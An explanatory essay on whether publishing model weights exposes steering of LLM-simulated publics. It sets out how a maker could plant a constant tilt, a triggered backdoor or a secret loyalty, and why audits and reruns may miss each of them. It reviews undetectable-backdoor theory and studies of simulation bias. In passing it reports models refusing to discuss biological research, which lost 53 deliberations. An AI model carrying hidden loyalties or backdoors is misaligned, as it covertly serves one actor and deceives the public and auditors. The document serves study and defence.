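# Why publishing model weights may not expose steering of a simulated public

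## What is a simulated public, and what is publishing the model's weights meant to guarantee?

A simulated public is a set of language-model agents, each playing a citizen, whose answers or debates stand in for those of a real population. An organiser, such as a company or a government department, puts a question to the agents, lets them answer or argue, and draws a conclusion from their responses. Most people lack the time for real consultation, and many policy questions demand technical knowledge that few people can learn in an evening. A simulated debate avoids both problems, and the organiser can run it thousands of times.

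The conclusion depends on the model, though, and a maker with a stake in the outcome could steer it, that is, deliberately train it so that the simulated citizens lean towards the conclusions the maker prefers. One proposed safeguard is to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can inspect them. People who offer or accept that safeguard may have quite different guarantees in mind, and published weights support some of them far better than others.

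### Language models, weights and personas

A language model takes in text and computes, for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The weights are the numbers that turn the input into those probabilities. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts them little by little until the model predicts its training text well, and later rounds adjust them further so that the model responds more like a helpful assistant. Large models have billions of weights or more. The weights stay fixed after training, and no single weight has a meaning that a person could read from it.

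A persona is the description of a citizen (age, region, life story, views) that an agent receives as part of its input. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper that defends social simulation with language models, describes two ways to write one. The simpler way is to list demographic labels, which can lead the model to stereotype. The richer way is to include the transcript of a long interview with a real person. Because a persona is only text in either case, a thousand simulated citizens can be one set of weights run on a thousand descriptions, so they all share any disposition in the weights.

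*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a practical guide for language researchers, sorts models by how much their makers release. Commercial models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini series, run only on the owner's servers. Open-weight models, such as Meta's LLaMA and the DeepSeek models, can be downloaded by anyone. Fully open models, such as Pythia, OLMo 2 and Apertus, can also be downloaded, and their makers publish the training data and the training process as well. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) points out that many models described as "open" come with trained weights but without the data or the details of the method. Outsiders who download an open-weight model therefore get its weights without the record of how they were produced that comes with a fully open model.

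How much of a model is released determines what an outside examiner can do. An examiner with black-box access can send inputs to the model and see its outputs, but not its weights. White-box access provides the full description of the model, including every weight. Publishing the weights gives white-box access to anyone with the hardware to use it.

### One simulated deliberation, from persona to policy

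*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which AI agents deliberate on behalf of individual people. The team, from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, developed the system on simulated citizens before bringing in real ones. Those earlier runs used only agents, so their public was fully simulated. A debate about AI in biological research shows how a simulated public works.

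The simulation begins with a bank of 368 personas. For each one, the team drew characteristics such as age, gender and occupation from distributions that match the US population, and had a language model write a description of a person with those characteristics. The personas stood in for participants while the team built the system. Anthis and colleagues state that they do not intend these simulations as accurate forecasts of human behaviour.

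A second agent, the representative, then interviews the persona, with language models generating both sides of the conversation. The representative lists four priorities among which the group will split a budget: holding AI developers responsible when others use their systems to make bioweapons, freedom for scientists, medical innovation, and tight restrictions. It asks how the persona would divide the money, then asks two follow-up questions. In the published sample transcript, the persona talks like someone from a trade with strict safety codes. It puts accountability and restrictions first and asks for signed records of safety tests. When the representative raises the risk of slowing urgent medical research, the persona replies that standard checklists built into the scientists' software would take seconds.

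Five representatives then meet in a text chat under aliases. Each sends one message per round, and they are instructed to attribute views to the people they represent and never to invent any. After the round, another agent, the Policy Writer, drafts a sentence or two of policy followed by a budget that adds up to 100%. It revises the draft after the next round, and its last draft is the group's policy.

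In the first large test, the representatives held 1,000 deliberations to write rules for governing swarms of AI agents. They agreed too easily. The Policy Writer ended every discussion at the earliest round its instructions allowed, and 916 of the 1,000 final policies required humans to approve some class of action before the swarm takes it. The team then switched to budgets because a fixed sum forces a conflict. It analysed 5,947 of the 6,000 budget deliberations it started. The other 53 were lost because models refused to discuss biological research.

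To measure a persona's influence, the team compared the budget it wanted beforehand with the budget the group ended on. If the persona wants shares p₁ to p₄ and the group settles on g₁ to g₄, the similarity is

100 − ½ (|p₁ − g₁| + |p₂ − g₂| + |p₃ − g₃| + |p₄ − g₄|).

A persona that wants 40, 30, 20 and 10 and gets 30, 30, 20 and 20 thus scores 90. The team varied six factors at random, and five mattered. The group's budget ended up closer to a persona's preferences when the persona told its representative to write longer messages, to cooperate less or to state the preferences as numbers, and when the representative spoke later in the round. Instructions to argue more or less analytically made no difference. The fifth factor was the model behind the representative. Personas whose representative ran on Claude-Opus-5 had more influence than those with any of the other four models, and personas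 with Mistral-Large had less. The choice of model therefore changed how much influence a persona had, though there was no sign that anybody had intended this.

Having a representative had a real but modest effect, bringing the final budget about six points closer to what the persona wanted. In a second run of 6,000 deliberations, with only Gemini models as representatives, the similarity between the two averaged 75.0 points, compared with 68.8 for the budgets of groups in which the persona had no representative. Most of the similarity would therefore have been there without representation.

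### What the human participants preferred

Anthis and colleagues then ran a preregistered study (they filed their hypotheses before collecting data) with 746 people from a US-representative online sample. Each person tried three ways of making a budget, in random order and on different topics. In one, the person joined the chat directly, alongside four agents playing citizens. In another, an agent interviewed the person and spoke for them. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the person and then worked out a budget alone.

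People were most satisfied when they spoke for themselves. On a ten-point scale, they rated direct discussion 7.6, representation by an agent 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. The headline result is that representation closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% is consistent with scores from a questionnaire that people filled in after each process, but the standardised effects reported for the side-by-side rating at the end of the study (0.33 against 0.57) imply a share closer to 58%. Representation and direct discussion did not differ significantly on fairness.

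The other speakers in the study's "direct discussion" were machines, so no participant deliberated with other people. When asked how being represented would compare with a discussion among humans, participants were evenly split. A person can also find a process pleasant and fair without being able to tell whether the final budget is the one a real assembly would have chosen. Most participants (80%) were at least moderately worried that hostile actors could manipulate such a system to gain influence over the policy. The experiments measured influence through the instructions that citizens give their agents, but did not test tampering with the model itself by its maker.

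Anthis and colleagues therefore recommend the method as an amplifier of human input "rather than a replacement". This rules out the most tempting use of a simulated public, which is to consult it instead of the real public.

### The case for open models

Researchers who use language models in place of human subjects have good reasons to want the weights. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* reports that its contributors, while revising a paper, could no longer reproduce their own initial results, probably because the provider had changed the model. In psychology, *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) calls on researchers to prioritise open models and standardise what they report. Two members of that group also worked on a consensus checklist for such reporting, *A reporting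 checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026).

The fullest argument comes from Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*. They find three faults in closed models. The first is that providers update their models, sometimes without notice, and retire old ones, whereas a downloaded model doesn't change. On one test, which asked whether a number is prime, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available.

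A commercial chat service combines the model with hidden instructions, filters, web search and other parts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model or one of these additions was responsible for an answer. Anyone with the weights can run the model without them. They can also read the probability of every possible reply, whereas a closed service returns little besides text. This is useful for examining a simulated public, because an examiner could compute how likely each persona is to answer yes instead of sampling a few replies and counting.

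These arguments apply even more strongly to simulated publics. Dunn, Schultz and Musser (2026), in *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses*, distinguish analyses in which a language model only helped write the code from analyses whose results depend on a live model. They advise scientists to avoid depending on a live model where possible. Researchers who simulate a public cannot follow that advice, because the model's output is their data. If the model changes or becomes unavailable, they lose the evidence for their conclusion.

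Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, treats reproducibility as a political requirement as well as a scientific one. He writes about software that helps large numbers of real citizens deliberate online. He argues that democratic decisions should be transparent, which for an algorithm means that others can easily replicate the computation that led to the outcome. He doubts that language models can meet this requirement. Because they have trillions of hidden parameters, he considers replication unfeasible even for someone who has the random seeds (the starting numbers that fix the software's chance choices). If nobody can replicate an outcome in practice, it cannot be justified to the citizens who have to live with it. He would therefore often prefer a simpler algorithm that does the job less well, at least where the stakes are high.

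Taken literally, Grossi's objection is too strong for open-weight models, because a university with enough hardware can download one and run it again, as Michaelov and colleagues recommend. But two parts of the objection still hold. Most citizens have no such hardware, so they would have to trust whoever does. And a second run yields the same output without a reason for it, so a voter who asks why the simulated assembly cut a budget would still have no answer.

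### Four claims behind "the weights are public"

Someone who defends a simulated public by pointing to its published weights may be claiming any of the following:

1. Others can repeat the run and get the same result.
2. Nobody swapped or altered the model after its release.
3. Nobody planted anything in the model before its release.
4. The result matches what the real public would conclude.

Publishing a model's weights helps most with repeating a simulation, but the weights alone are not enough. A replicator also needs the personas, the instructions to every agent, the speaking order, the rule for picking words and the random seeds. Experiments by Anthis and colleagues show that such details change the outcome. Even with all of these, Michaelov and colleagues note that differences in hardware, software versions and numerical precision can change a model's behaviour. *Large Language Models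 for Software Engineering* (2025) says that complete replication with open models requires strict control of the computing environment. Anthis and colleagues promise to release their full code and data, but their Policy Writer ran on Gemini-3.6-Flash, so a replicator would still depend on Google for that model.

Publication also helps against a later swap, because two people can compare their copies of the weights and confirm that they hold the same file. This doesn't show that the organiser used that file for the recorded debate. The best evidence of that is an exact repetition. If the published weights reproduce the debate word for word from the recorded inputs and seeds, they very probably produced it the first time. If small numerical differences prevent an exact match, the comparison has to be statistical and could miss a subtle substitution.

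Neither guarantee covers what the maker did before the release. Suppose a maker trains a model to favour low taxes and publishes exactly that model. An auditor downloads it, confirms that the file is the published one, repeats the debate and gets the same low-tax conclusion. These checks only compare the model with itself. To find out whether the maker steered the model, the auditor would have to compare it with the one that honest training would have produced, which publishing the weights does not provide. Repetition may even mislead, because ten independent laboratories that reproduce a steered result look like ten confirmations even though they all ran the same weights.

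The lean in this example is present on every input. A maker could also plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret feature, called the trigger. Rerunning the model is even less effective at detecting a backdoor. An auditor who reruns last year's debate on housing learns how the model behaves on those inputs, but not how it would behave in a debate next year whose wording contains the trigger.

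Advocates of openness can fairly reply that publishing the weights was never meant only to let others repeat runs. It also gives experts white-box access, so they can search the weights for planted behaviour, which no closed model permits. Publication by itself provides a fixed object that people can inspect. To rule out tampering, somebody must also search the weights, and the search must be good enough to find what a capable maker has hidden. Whether any search can be that good is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one.

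Whether the simulated public matches the real one is a separate question, because a model that nobody has tampered with can still give answers that differ from what people think. Anthis, Liu and colleagues list five general obstacles to accurate simulation, including a lack of human diversity and a tendency to please, and none of them requires bad intent. Michaelov and colleagues, who support open models, concede that openness cannot guarantee that a model's outputs are valid measures of what a researcher wants to measure. Researchers can test the match by asking real people and comparing the answers, which works just as well with a closed model. A good match on the questions tested would not rule out tampering, since a question nobody has asked yet could trigger a backdoor.

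## How could the model's maker steer a simulated public, and would the results show it?

Suppose a city asks 640 simulated citizens whether it should charge drivers to enter the centre. With an honestly trained model, 48% would be in favour. The model's maker wants the charge to go ahead, perhaps because it also sells the enforcement cameras, and a few more points would produce a majority. It could plant a constant tilt, a backdoor or a secret loyalty. These differ mainly in what the company must still control after publishing the weights, and in how much of the steering would be present in an ordinary test run.

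### A tilt, a backdoor or a loyalty

A constant tilt is a bias present on every input. The company trains the model so that its citizens favor such charges slightly more, whatever the persona or the wording of the question, and 52% say yes. The company needs to do nothing more after the release, because anyone who runs the weights gets the tilted result. But every test run also contains the tilt, so it can escape notice only if it is small or resembles the errors of models that nobody has steered.

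A backdoor avoids that exposure. Until the trigger appears, the model returns 48%, as an unsteered model would, so a test run without the trigger shows no steering. But to steer the run that counts, the company has to get particular words into the agenda, the briefing or a persona.

According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises a paper by Kwon and colleagues, a model has a secret loyalty when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, and has not disclosed this. The loyalty does not depend on particular words. The summary places loyalties on two scales. The first covers what activates the loyalty, from a narrow trigger chosen by the attacker to the model's continuous assessment of the context. The second covers what the model then does, from an action fixed in advance to actions it selects as it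 goes. A classic backdoor is at the narrow end of both scales, and Lamerton and Roger (2026), who trained loyalties into open-weight models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, also treat the difference as one of degree.

In the road-charge case, a loyal model might favour the camera business whenever a question touches on it. Its citizens might bring up traffic deaths in one debate and clean air in another, so an auditor would find no phrase common to the transcripts. The company only has to wait for a relevant question, and it can foresee many of them. A developer of language models, for instance, can expect governments to consult the public about rules for AI. The simulated debates of Anthis and colleagues were about AI policy, and their agents ran on models from companies with a stake in it. Nothing suggests that anyone steered those debates, but a developer with a loyal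 model would not have needed to arrange the topic.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) distinguishes secret loyalties from overt ones, such as a directive that a developer documents in its published specification. Governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties, but secret ones are designed to escape all three. The abstract also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive queries. A habit like that could arise without anyone planning it, but it could still affect a simulated public, which would debate politically sensitive questions.

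### Who can supply a trigger

The text that goes into a simulation comes from several contributors. The organiser writes the agenda. A ministry or a contractor may write the briefing, and the personas may come from a public dataset or another language model. If real people take part through agents, the input also includes their interview answers. Any contributor could insert a trigger, either on purpose or unknowingly by copying a passage that the model's maker had supplied.

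If the maker also runs the consultation, it can write the trigger into the agenda. If the city runs it and writes every text independently, the maker needs an accomplice or a trigger that will occur anyway, such as the official name of a bill. A trigger that occurs anyway loses most of its secrecy, because an auditor who rehearses the debate with the real agenda will set it off too.

A trigger's effect also depends on where it is placed. Every agent has to read the agenda, so a phrase there can shift all 640 citizens at once. A phrase in a single persona directly affects only that citizen, though the citizen's messages may influence others in the room. To change the result through personas, the maker would therefore need either a very close vote or triggers in many personas.

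### One model behind every citizen

Respondents in an ordinary poll make mistakes for different reasons, such as misreading a question or rushing, and many of these mistakes cancel out across hundreds of people. Simulated citizens share one set of weights, so a bias in those weights does not cancel out.

Let *p* be the share of the real public that would say yes, and let *b* be the error common to all the citizens a model plays. The simulated share then settles around *q* = *p* + *b*. With *n* independent answers, the expected squared error of the result is

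*b*² + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*.

Adding personas shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the first, which is the common error. That error may come from an accident of training, a deliberate bias, or both. The formula and the simulation's result include only the sum of the two, so neither shows how much of the error was deliberate.

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) demonstrated such a common error with models that are now long out of date. A language model wrote life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, who then debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Between rounds, the team privately asked each agent to rate the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10. Some debates included an extra agent that was told only that it was an American, and the team used its answers to measure the model's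 own stance. Its ratings stayed steady while the partisans' ratings moved towards them. The partisans' ratings moved the same way when the extra agent was absent. Even Republicans who debated only other Republicans became more moderate, whereas a study of real Labour and Conservative supporters in England had found that like-minded groups moved further apart.

The team then kept the personas the same and retrained the model, Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, on 2,000 answers it had written while playing a partisan. The training took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. After training on Republican answers, all the agents, including the Democrat, rated climate change as less serious. This had the effect of a constant tilt, though the team had not intended one. The strongest version cut the neutral agent's rating of racism as a problem from 8.4 to 0.4, but lost only about two points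 on each of two standard tests of knowledge and common sense. Anyone who asked that model about racism would have noticed a swing of eight points out of ten. But a maker who needs four points in a hundred can use a far weaker tilt, which a fall in general ability is unlikely to reveal.

Ordinary training with no political purpose also shifts simulated opinion. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of six open models. The base version was trained only to predict text, and the aligned version was trained further to be helpful and inoffensive. In one experiment, the prompt gave a persona an attitude toward some group, such as dislike, and asked for the persona's opinion of that group. The base models gave an opinion consistent with the assigned attitude almost 80% of the time,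 and the aligned models did so nearly 20 percentage points less often. A third of the prompts called for dislike, and about a third of the base models' answers contained something negative, compared with about 9% of the aligned models' answers.

Lyman and colleagues also compared the models with people by building personas from 1,322 survey respondents and having each persona list four words for Republicans and four for Democrats, as the respondents had done. Alignment training brought the models closer to the human answers on some measures, such as how often the words referred to social groups, but overshot on others, so neither version was closer throughout. For example, the respondents had used more negative and extreme words about Republicans than about Democrats, and alignment training greatly reduced that gap in the models' answers.

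A maker can train an honest model in many defensible ways, each with its own effect on what simulated citizens say. It could try several and release the model whose lean it prefers. That choice would steer the results, but a search of the weights would find nothing planted.

Differences between makers' models can be hard to predict. *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well two Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5) and two American ones (GPT-4o and Llama-3.3) could imitate individual respondents to an American and a Chinese survey. On most topics the four were about equally accurate. On abortion they differed, but not by country, so an auditor who expected a model to favour the views of its home country would have looked for the wrong pattern. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3 matched the answers of 65% and 59% of Democrats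 but only 40% and 33% of Republicans. Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o were more accurate for Republicans, matching 53% and 60% of them but only 33% and 22% of Democrats.

Another question in the Chinese survey was whether a rich person deserves better medical services. Qwen2.5 correctly predicted the answers of 55% of low-income respondents, while none of the other three models reached 15%. It did so by giving the same answer for 99.89% of the low-income personas, whatever else their descriptions said, and that answer happened to be a common one. All four models have since had successors, so the particular scores matter less than the fact that a model can score well without using most of the persona.

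### 640 Korean personas and eight questions

Newer models still have the problem. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated citizens hold the opinions of the people they represent and whether debate changes their minds. The researchers, from KAIST and Seoul National University in South Korea, took 640 Korean personas from a public dataset, balanced by sex, age, education and region. Each persona had a written life story and chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions. The questions and real people's answers to them came from two national surveys, one of 3,008 people and one of 2,800.

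Six models played the personas: three from OpenAI (GPT-6-sol, GPT-6-luna and the older GPT-4.1-mini), plus Claude-Haiku-5.5, Qwen-3.8-flash and DeepSeek-V4.1. Averaged over the eight questions, each model's results differed from the surveys by between 23 and 31 percentage points. The table shows the percentage of real respondents who chose the position named first, and the lowest and highest percentages among the models.

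| Position | Real survey | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection before economic growth | 68 | 69 | 100 |
| Stronger penalties before voluntary efforts | 54 | 1 | 43 |
| Adapting to climate change before the energy transition | 70 | 81 | 100 |
| Renewable energy before recycling technology | 51 | 12 | 71 |
| Flexible work before higher parental-leave benefits | 61 | 80 | 100 |
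| Childcare support before a better curriculum | 58 | 43 | 92 |
| Tax benefits before cash support for families | 56 | 2 | 11 |
| Looser limits on home loans before special housing provisions for families | 53 | 16 | 100 |

On five of the eight questions, all six models erred in the same direction, so averaging them would not have cancelled the error. In the starkest case, cash support for families, a majority of real respondents preferred tax benefits, but at most 11% of any model's simulated citizens did.

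Richer personas did not help much. With no persona, GPT-6-sol's answers differed from the surveys by 41 points on average. Adding sex, age, education and region cut the gap to 30, and adding a full life story left it at 31. The personas also often got the differences between groups wrong. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons such as "do older people favour this more than younger people?", and GPT-6-sol got the direction right in 49, reversed it in 51 and tied in 10. No model got the direction right in more than half.

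The personas also varied less from one individual to another than real people do. On the original questionnaires, which offer eight or nine options on some questions, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choice 4 to 8% of the time. Two GPT-6-sol personas matched on those characteristics did so 46 to 47% of the time.

GPT-6-sol was still 31 points off on the comparable questions when given the original questionnaire, so the forced choice between two positions does not alone explain the error. A smaller English-language test with 256 American personas gave a gap of 33 points. The team ran the models with reasoning mode off, so the results may not carry over to models that reason at length before they answer.

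### Debates that end where the model leads

An organiser might hope that debate would correct a lean, since citizens on the losing side could argue against it. Jang and colleagues put the personas in rooms of six, usually three on each side, for three rounds of discussion. Each persona spoke once per round, after reading everything said so far. A private survey recorded its position before the debate and after every round.

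The transcripts looked like deliberation. Agents answered one another's points, gave more reasons over time, and between 35 and 50% of them changed sides. Yet the starting line-up had little influence on a room's final split of opinion. With GPT-6-sol, the team also filled rooms entirely with supporters or entirely with opponents. On six of the seven questions that allowed the test, these rooms finished close to the balanced ones, sometimes with a majority for a position that nobody in the room had held at the start. The starting line-up still mattered on some questions, such as the one about climate technology.

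To see what the conversation contributed, the team ran the same agents in monologues, where each agent saw only its own earlier statements. The monologues ended nearly where the debates did, so a large part of the movement that looked like persuasion happened without other speakers. On the choice between environmental protection and growth, GPT-6-sol rooms ended with an average of 5.70 of six agents favoring protection in both conditions. For five of the six models, the average difference between debates and monologues across questions was too small to matter (its likely range lay within half an agent per room). Qwen-3.8-flash was the exception. Other speakers had some effect in individual rooms, mostly on the question about penalties, where GPT-6-sol's personas were most divided.

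This helps a maker who wants to steer, because the same weights produce the arguments on both sides, so a bias in them does not have to face arguments from people who don't share it. In most of these rooms, the number seated on each side hardly affected the outcome, so an organiser who seats equal numbers may wrongly feel that this guarantees fairness.

However, the instructions can override the model's tendencies. When the team added one line to an agent's first speaking turn reminding it which side it supported, hardly any GPT-6-sol agents changed sides, compared with about half without the reminder. The share that changed sides also fell in the other models, to between 1 and 27%. So whoever writes the instruction templates can decide whether agents change sides, and could use them to steer the simulated public even if the model is unbiased.

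### A real deliberation for comparison

Simulated debates rarely have a real counterpart, but in 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Its organisers surveyed a panel of citizens before giving them any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day discussion. Among those who chose a side, 57.0% wanted to resume construction at the start, 59.3% after the materials and 59.2% after the discussion.

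Jang and colleagues built 498 agents using the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real respondents to the first survey. Although the sample matched the panel's initial opinions, the agents' support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, and five of the six models differed significantly from the panel. The models did better on group differences than in the eight-question test, and usually identified which of two groups was more in favour.

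The agents then read two short summaries, one for each side, which the researchers had written at almost equal length. This lowered support for construction in five of the six models. With Qwen-3.8-flash, support fell 28 points, from 89% to 61%. Support in the real panel had risen about two points after its members read their own, much fuller materials. Three rounds of debate in groups of six then shifted the results by up to another 18 points. By the end, all six models had a majority for halting construction, the opposite of what the real panel recommended. The monologues again finished within nine points of the debates.

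When asked directly, without a persona, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming. Replacing the plant's name with an invented one moved no model more than two points closer to the panel.

In a further test, each agent read an argument against its own position, and the team varied only its supposed author. When the argument was attributed to the agent's own last turn, 81 to 93% of agents switched sides, compared with 10 to 57% when it was attributed to another participant. Real people probably also defer to their own past statements, but a group whose members give each other's arguments so little weight is a poor model of public deliberation.

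The comparison is limited because the real session lasted three days and included experts, questions and moderators. Five facts about a person are also a thin basis for imitating them, so the personas may explain part of the failure. Even so, two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, written with no intent to mislead, moved one model by 28 points. Whoever writes a briefing can therefore strongly influence a simulated public even without a planted trigger.

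### Why a planted shift is hard to see

A four-point tilt is small beside these errors. A model steered by four points could also fall within the range of other companies' models, so an auditor who compared them, assuming they can't all be steered the same way, could miss the tilt. In the Korean test, the highest and lowest of the six models differed by nine points even on the question where they agreed most closely, tax benefits against cash. On housing they differed by 84.

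Steering can even bring a model's answers closer to real survey results, so an auditor who used closeness to the survey as the test of honesty could prefer the steered version. On the question about penalties, 54% of real respondents wanted stronger penalties and enforcement first, compared with 43% of GPT-6-sol's citizens. If a maker who favoured tougher enforcement added four points, the simulated share would rise to 47% and the model would look more accurate.

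Better models would narrow these gaps, and some progress can fairly be expected. A planted shift in opinions that surveys already measure would then be easier to see. But the point of simulating a deliberation is to learn what people would conclude after a debate they have not had, which no survey measures. Jang and colleagues contrast such debates with using several agents to solve problems whose answers can be checked, and note that for deliberation "no key exists". To get an answer key, the city would have to assemble real citizens, give them the materials and let them argue, and it would then have little need for the simulation. Shin-Kori is a rare case where simulated results could be checked afterwards, and all six models were wrong, with no sign that anyone had tampered with them.

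### The arithmetic of a four-point shift

In the best case for testing, the 640 answers about the road charge are independent. The standard error of a share near one half is then √(0.5 × 0.5 / 640), or about 2 points, which gives a 95% margin of about plus or minus 4 points. A single run that returns 52% is therefore compatible with a true share of 48%, so that result alone would not be grounds for suspicion.

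The shift still changes the likely result. A model that tends to 48% produces a majority for the charge in about 15% of such runs, and one that tends to 52% does so in about 83%. With 10,000 independent answers, the margin of error shrinks to one point but the planted shift remains four points, so the steered model produces a majority practically every time. A city that adds personas to make its consultation more reliable therefore makes the false majority more likely.

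Now give the auditor a clean reference, meaning the model that honest training would have produced. Detecting the difference between 48% and 52% at the 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of success, takes

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.48 × 0.52 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.04² ≈ 2,450

answers from each model. For a computer that is a small job. A tilt of two points would take four times as many answers, which is still feasible. So a constant tilt is easy to catch for anyone who has the right model to compare it with.

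Without that model, no number of answers is enough to show steering. A million answers would establish that the suspect model's share is 52.0%, within about a tenth of a point. An honest model with a slightly different training history might also tend to 52.0%, so the auditor could not tell from the share alone whether the suspect model had been steered. Access to the weights would remove the sampling error, but the auditor would still have nothing to compare the share with.

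Real personas are not independent draws, because many of them answer alike, as the Korean test found, and agents in the same room read the same messages. In the extreme case where every room of six ends unanimous, 640 citizens amount to about 107 separate observations, and the margin grows from 4 points to more than 9. The auditor would then need 2,450 rooms per model, or 14,700 agents. Giving both models the same personas would lower that number, so 2,450 is a guide to scale.

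Broad testing would at least include questions that trigger a secret loyalty. If one agenda question in a hundred involves the principal's business, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about a hundred such questions. The auditor would still need something to compare the answers with, again, to recognise them as steered.

If the maker uses a backdoor, the auditor may never see a steered answer. Suppose the trigger appears in one agenda text in a million. The chance of meeting it in 10,000 random tests is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. For a 95% chance the auditor would need about three million tests, and a maker can choose a trigger far rarer than one in a million. Even if one of the 10,000 tests did include the trigger, its result might not stand out. If each test polled 640 independent citizens on the road charge, the triggered test would probably come out about four points high,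 but roughly 200 of the others would come out at least that high by chance.

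## What does it mean for a backdoor to be undetectable?

An auditor who cannot run the three million tests needed to hit a rare trigger might search more cleverly, for instance by guessing which phrases a maker would pick. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that for some backdoors no clever choice of questions helps. Earlier researchers often called a backdoor "undetectable" if it got past existing defences, even though a better defence might later catch it. The paper uses a stricter definition from cryptography, under which no method that runs in a feasible time can detect the backdoor, including methods that nobody has invented yet.

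Their running example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The model is a classifier, which sorts each input into one of a few classes, here "approve" and "refuse". The company could build it so that a tiny change to an application, say in the last digits of the amount requested, guarantees approval, and could then sell that change to applicants. A simulated public fits the example if the whole simulation counts as one classifier, with the agenda as its input and the majority's yes or no as its output.

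### Train, Backdoor and Activate

Train, the honest procedure, takes examples and returns a classifier, *h*. Training involves random choices, so two runs on the same examples give different weights. Train can therefore produce many honest classifiers, some more likely than others.

A backdoor consists of two further procedures, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor takes examples, as Train does, but returns a classifier *h̃* and a secret key. Activate takes an input *x* and the key, and returns an input *x′* that is within a fixed small distance of *x* but gets the opposite answer from *h̃*. If yes is 1 and no is −1, then *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*). In the road-charge case, Activate would make a small change to the city's agenda that flips the simulated majority. For models with graded outputs, Goldwasser and colleagues give a second version in which the key holder also chooses which way the output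 moves.

All three procedures must be efficient, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a number *n*, the security parameter. The maker chooses *n*, and a larger *n* makes the backdoor harder to find, much as a longer password is harder to guess.

### The detection game

So far nothing requires the backdoor to be hidden. That requirement takes the form of a game. A referee tosses a fair coin and runs either Train or Backdoor, then gives the resulting classifier to a tester but keeps any key. The tester examines the model and answers "clean" or "backdoored". The tester's distinguishing advantage is

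| Pr("backdoored", given a backdoored model) − Pr("backdoored", given a clean model) |.

Suppose a tester flags 60% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones. The tester's advantage is the difference, 0.10, and the tester is right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who guesses. A tester who flags every model catches all the backdoored ones but also flags all the clean ones, so the advantage is zero. An auditing firm that advertises a high detection rate must therefore also report its false alarm rate to show that it can tell backdoored models from clean ones.

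Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if every efficient tester's advantage is negligible, which means that as *n* grows, the advantage eventually falls below 1 divided by any fixed power of *n* (1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and so on). For example, an advantage of 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/*n*² is not. At *n* = 128, 2⁻ⁿ is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ and 1/*n*² is about 1 in 16,000.

The definition allows the tester to know Train and run it for comparison. An undetectable backdoor therefore has to stay hidden even from a tester who has the clean reference that the city's auditor lacked.

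The definition also explains why backdoored models pass accuracy tests. If they were noticeably less accurate than clean models, a tester could win the game by measuring accuracy. An undetectable backdoor must therefore leave accuracy almost unchanged, and the inputs that trigger it must be extremely rare in ordinary data.

### What the tester may see and compute

The game has several versions, which differ in the tester's access to the model and in how much computing the tester may use.

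| Version | What the tester gets | Limit on computing | How alike the models must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic-access | Average scores on typical data, such as accuracy | A fixed set of averages | The averages differ by at most a stated amount |
| Black-box | The model's answers to any inputs the tester chooses | Feasible time | Negligible advantage |
| White-box, computational | The full description, including every weight | Feasible time | Negligible advantage |
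| White-box, statistical | The full description, including every weight | None | Advantage shrinks towards zero as the model grows |

The first three versions come from Goldwasser and colleagues. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adopts the statistical version, which relies on the total variation distance between honest and backdoored training. This distance is half the sum, over every model that could result, of the absolute difference between its probabilities under the two procedures.

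For example, if honest training can produce only four files, each with a probability of 25%, and the backdoored procedure produces the same four with probabilities of 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, the distance is ½ × (0.05 + 0 + 0 + 0.05) = 0.05. The best possible tester flags the first file, which gives an advantage of 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. The distance always equals the largest advantage that any tester could achieve, even with unlimited computing power.

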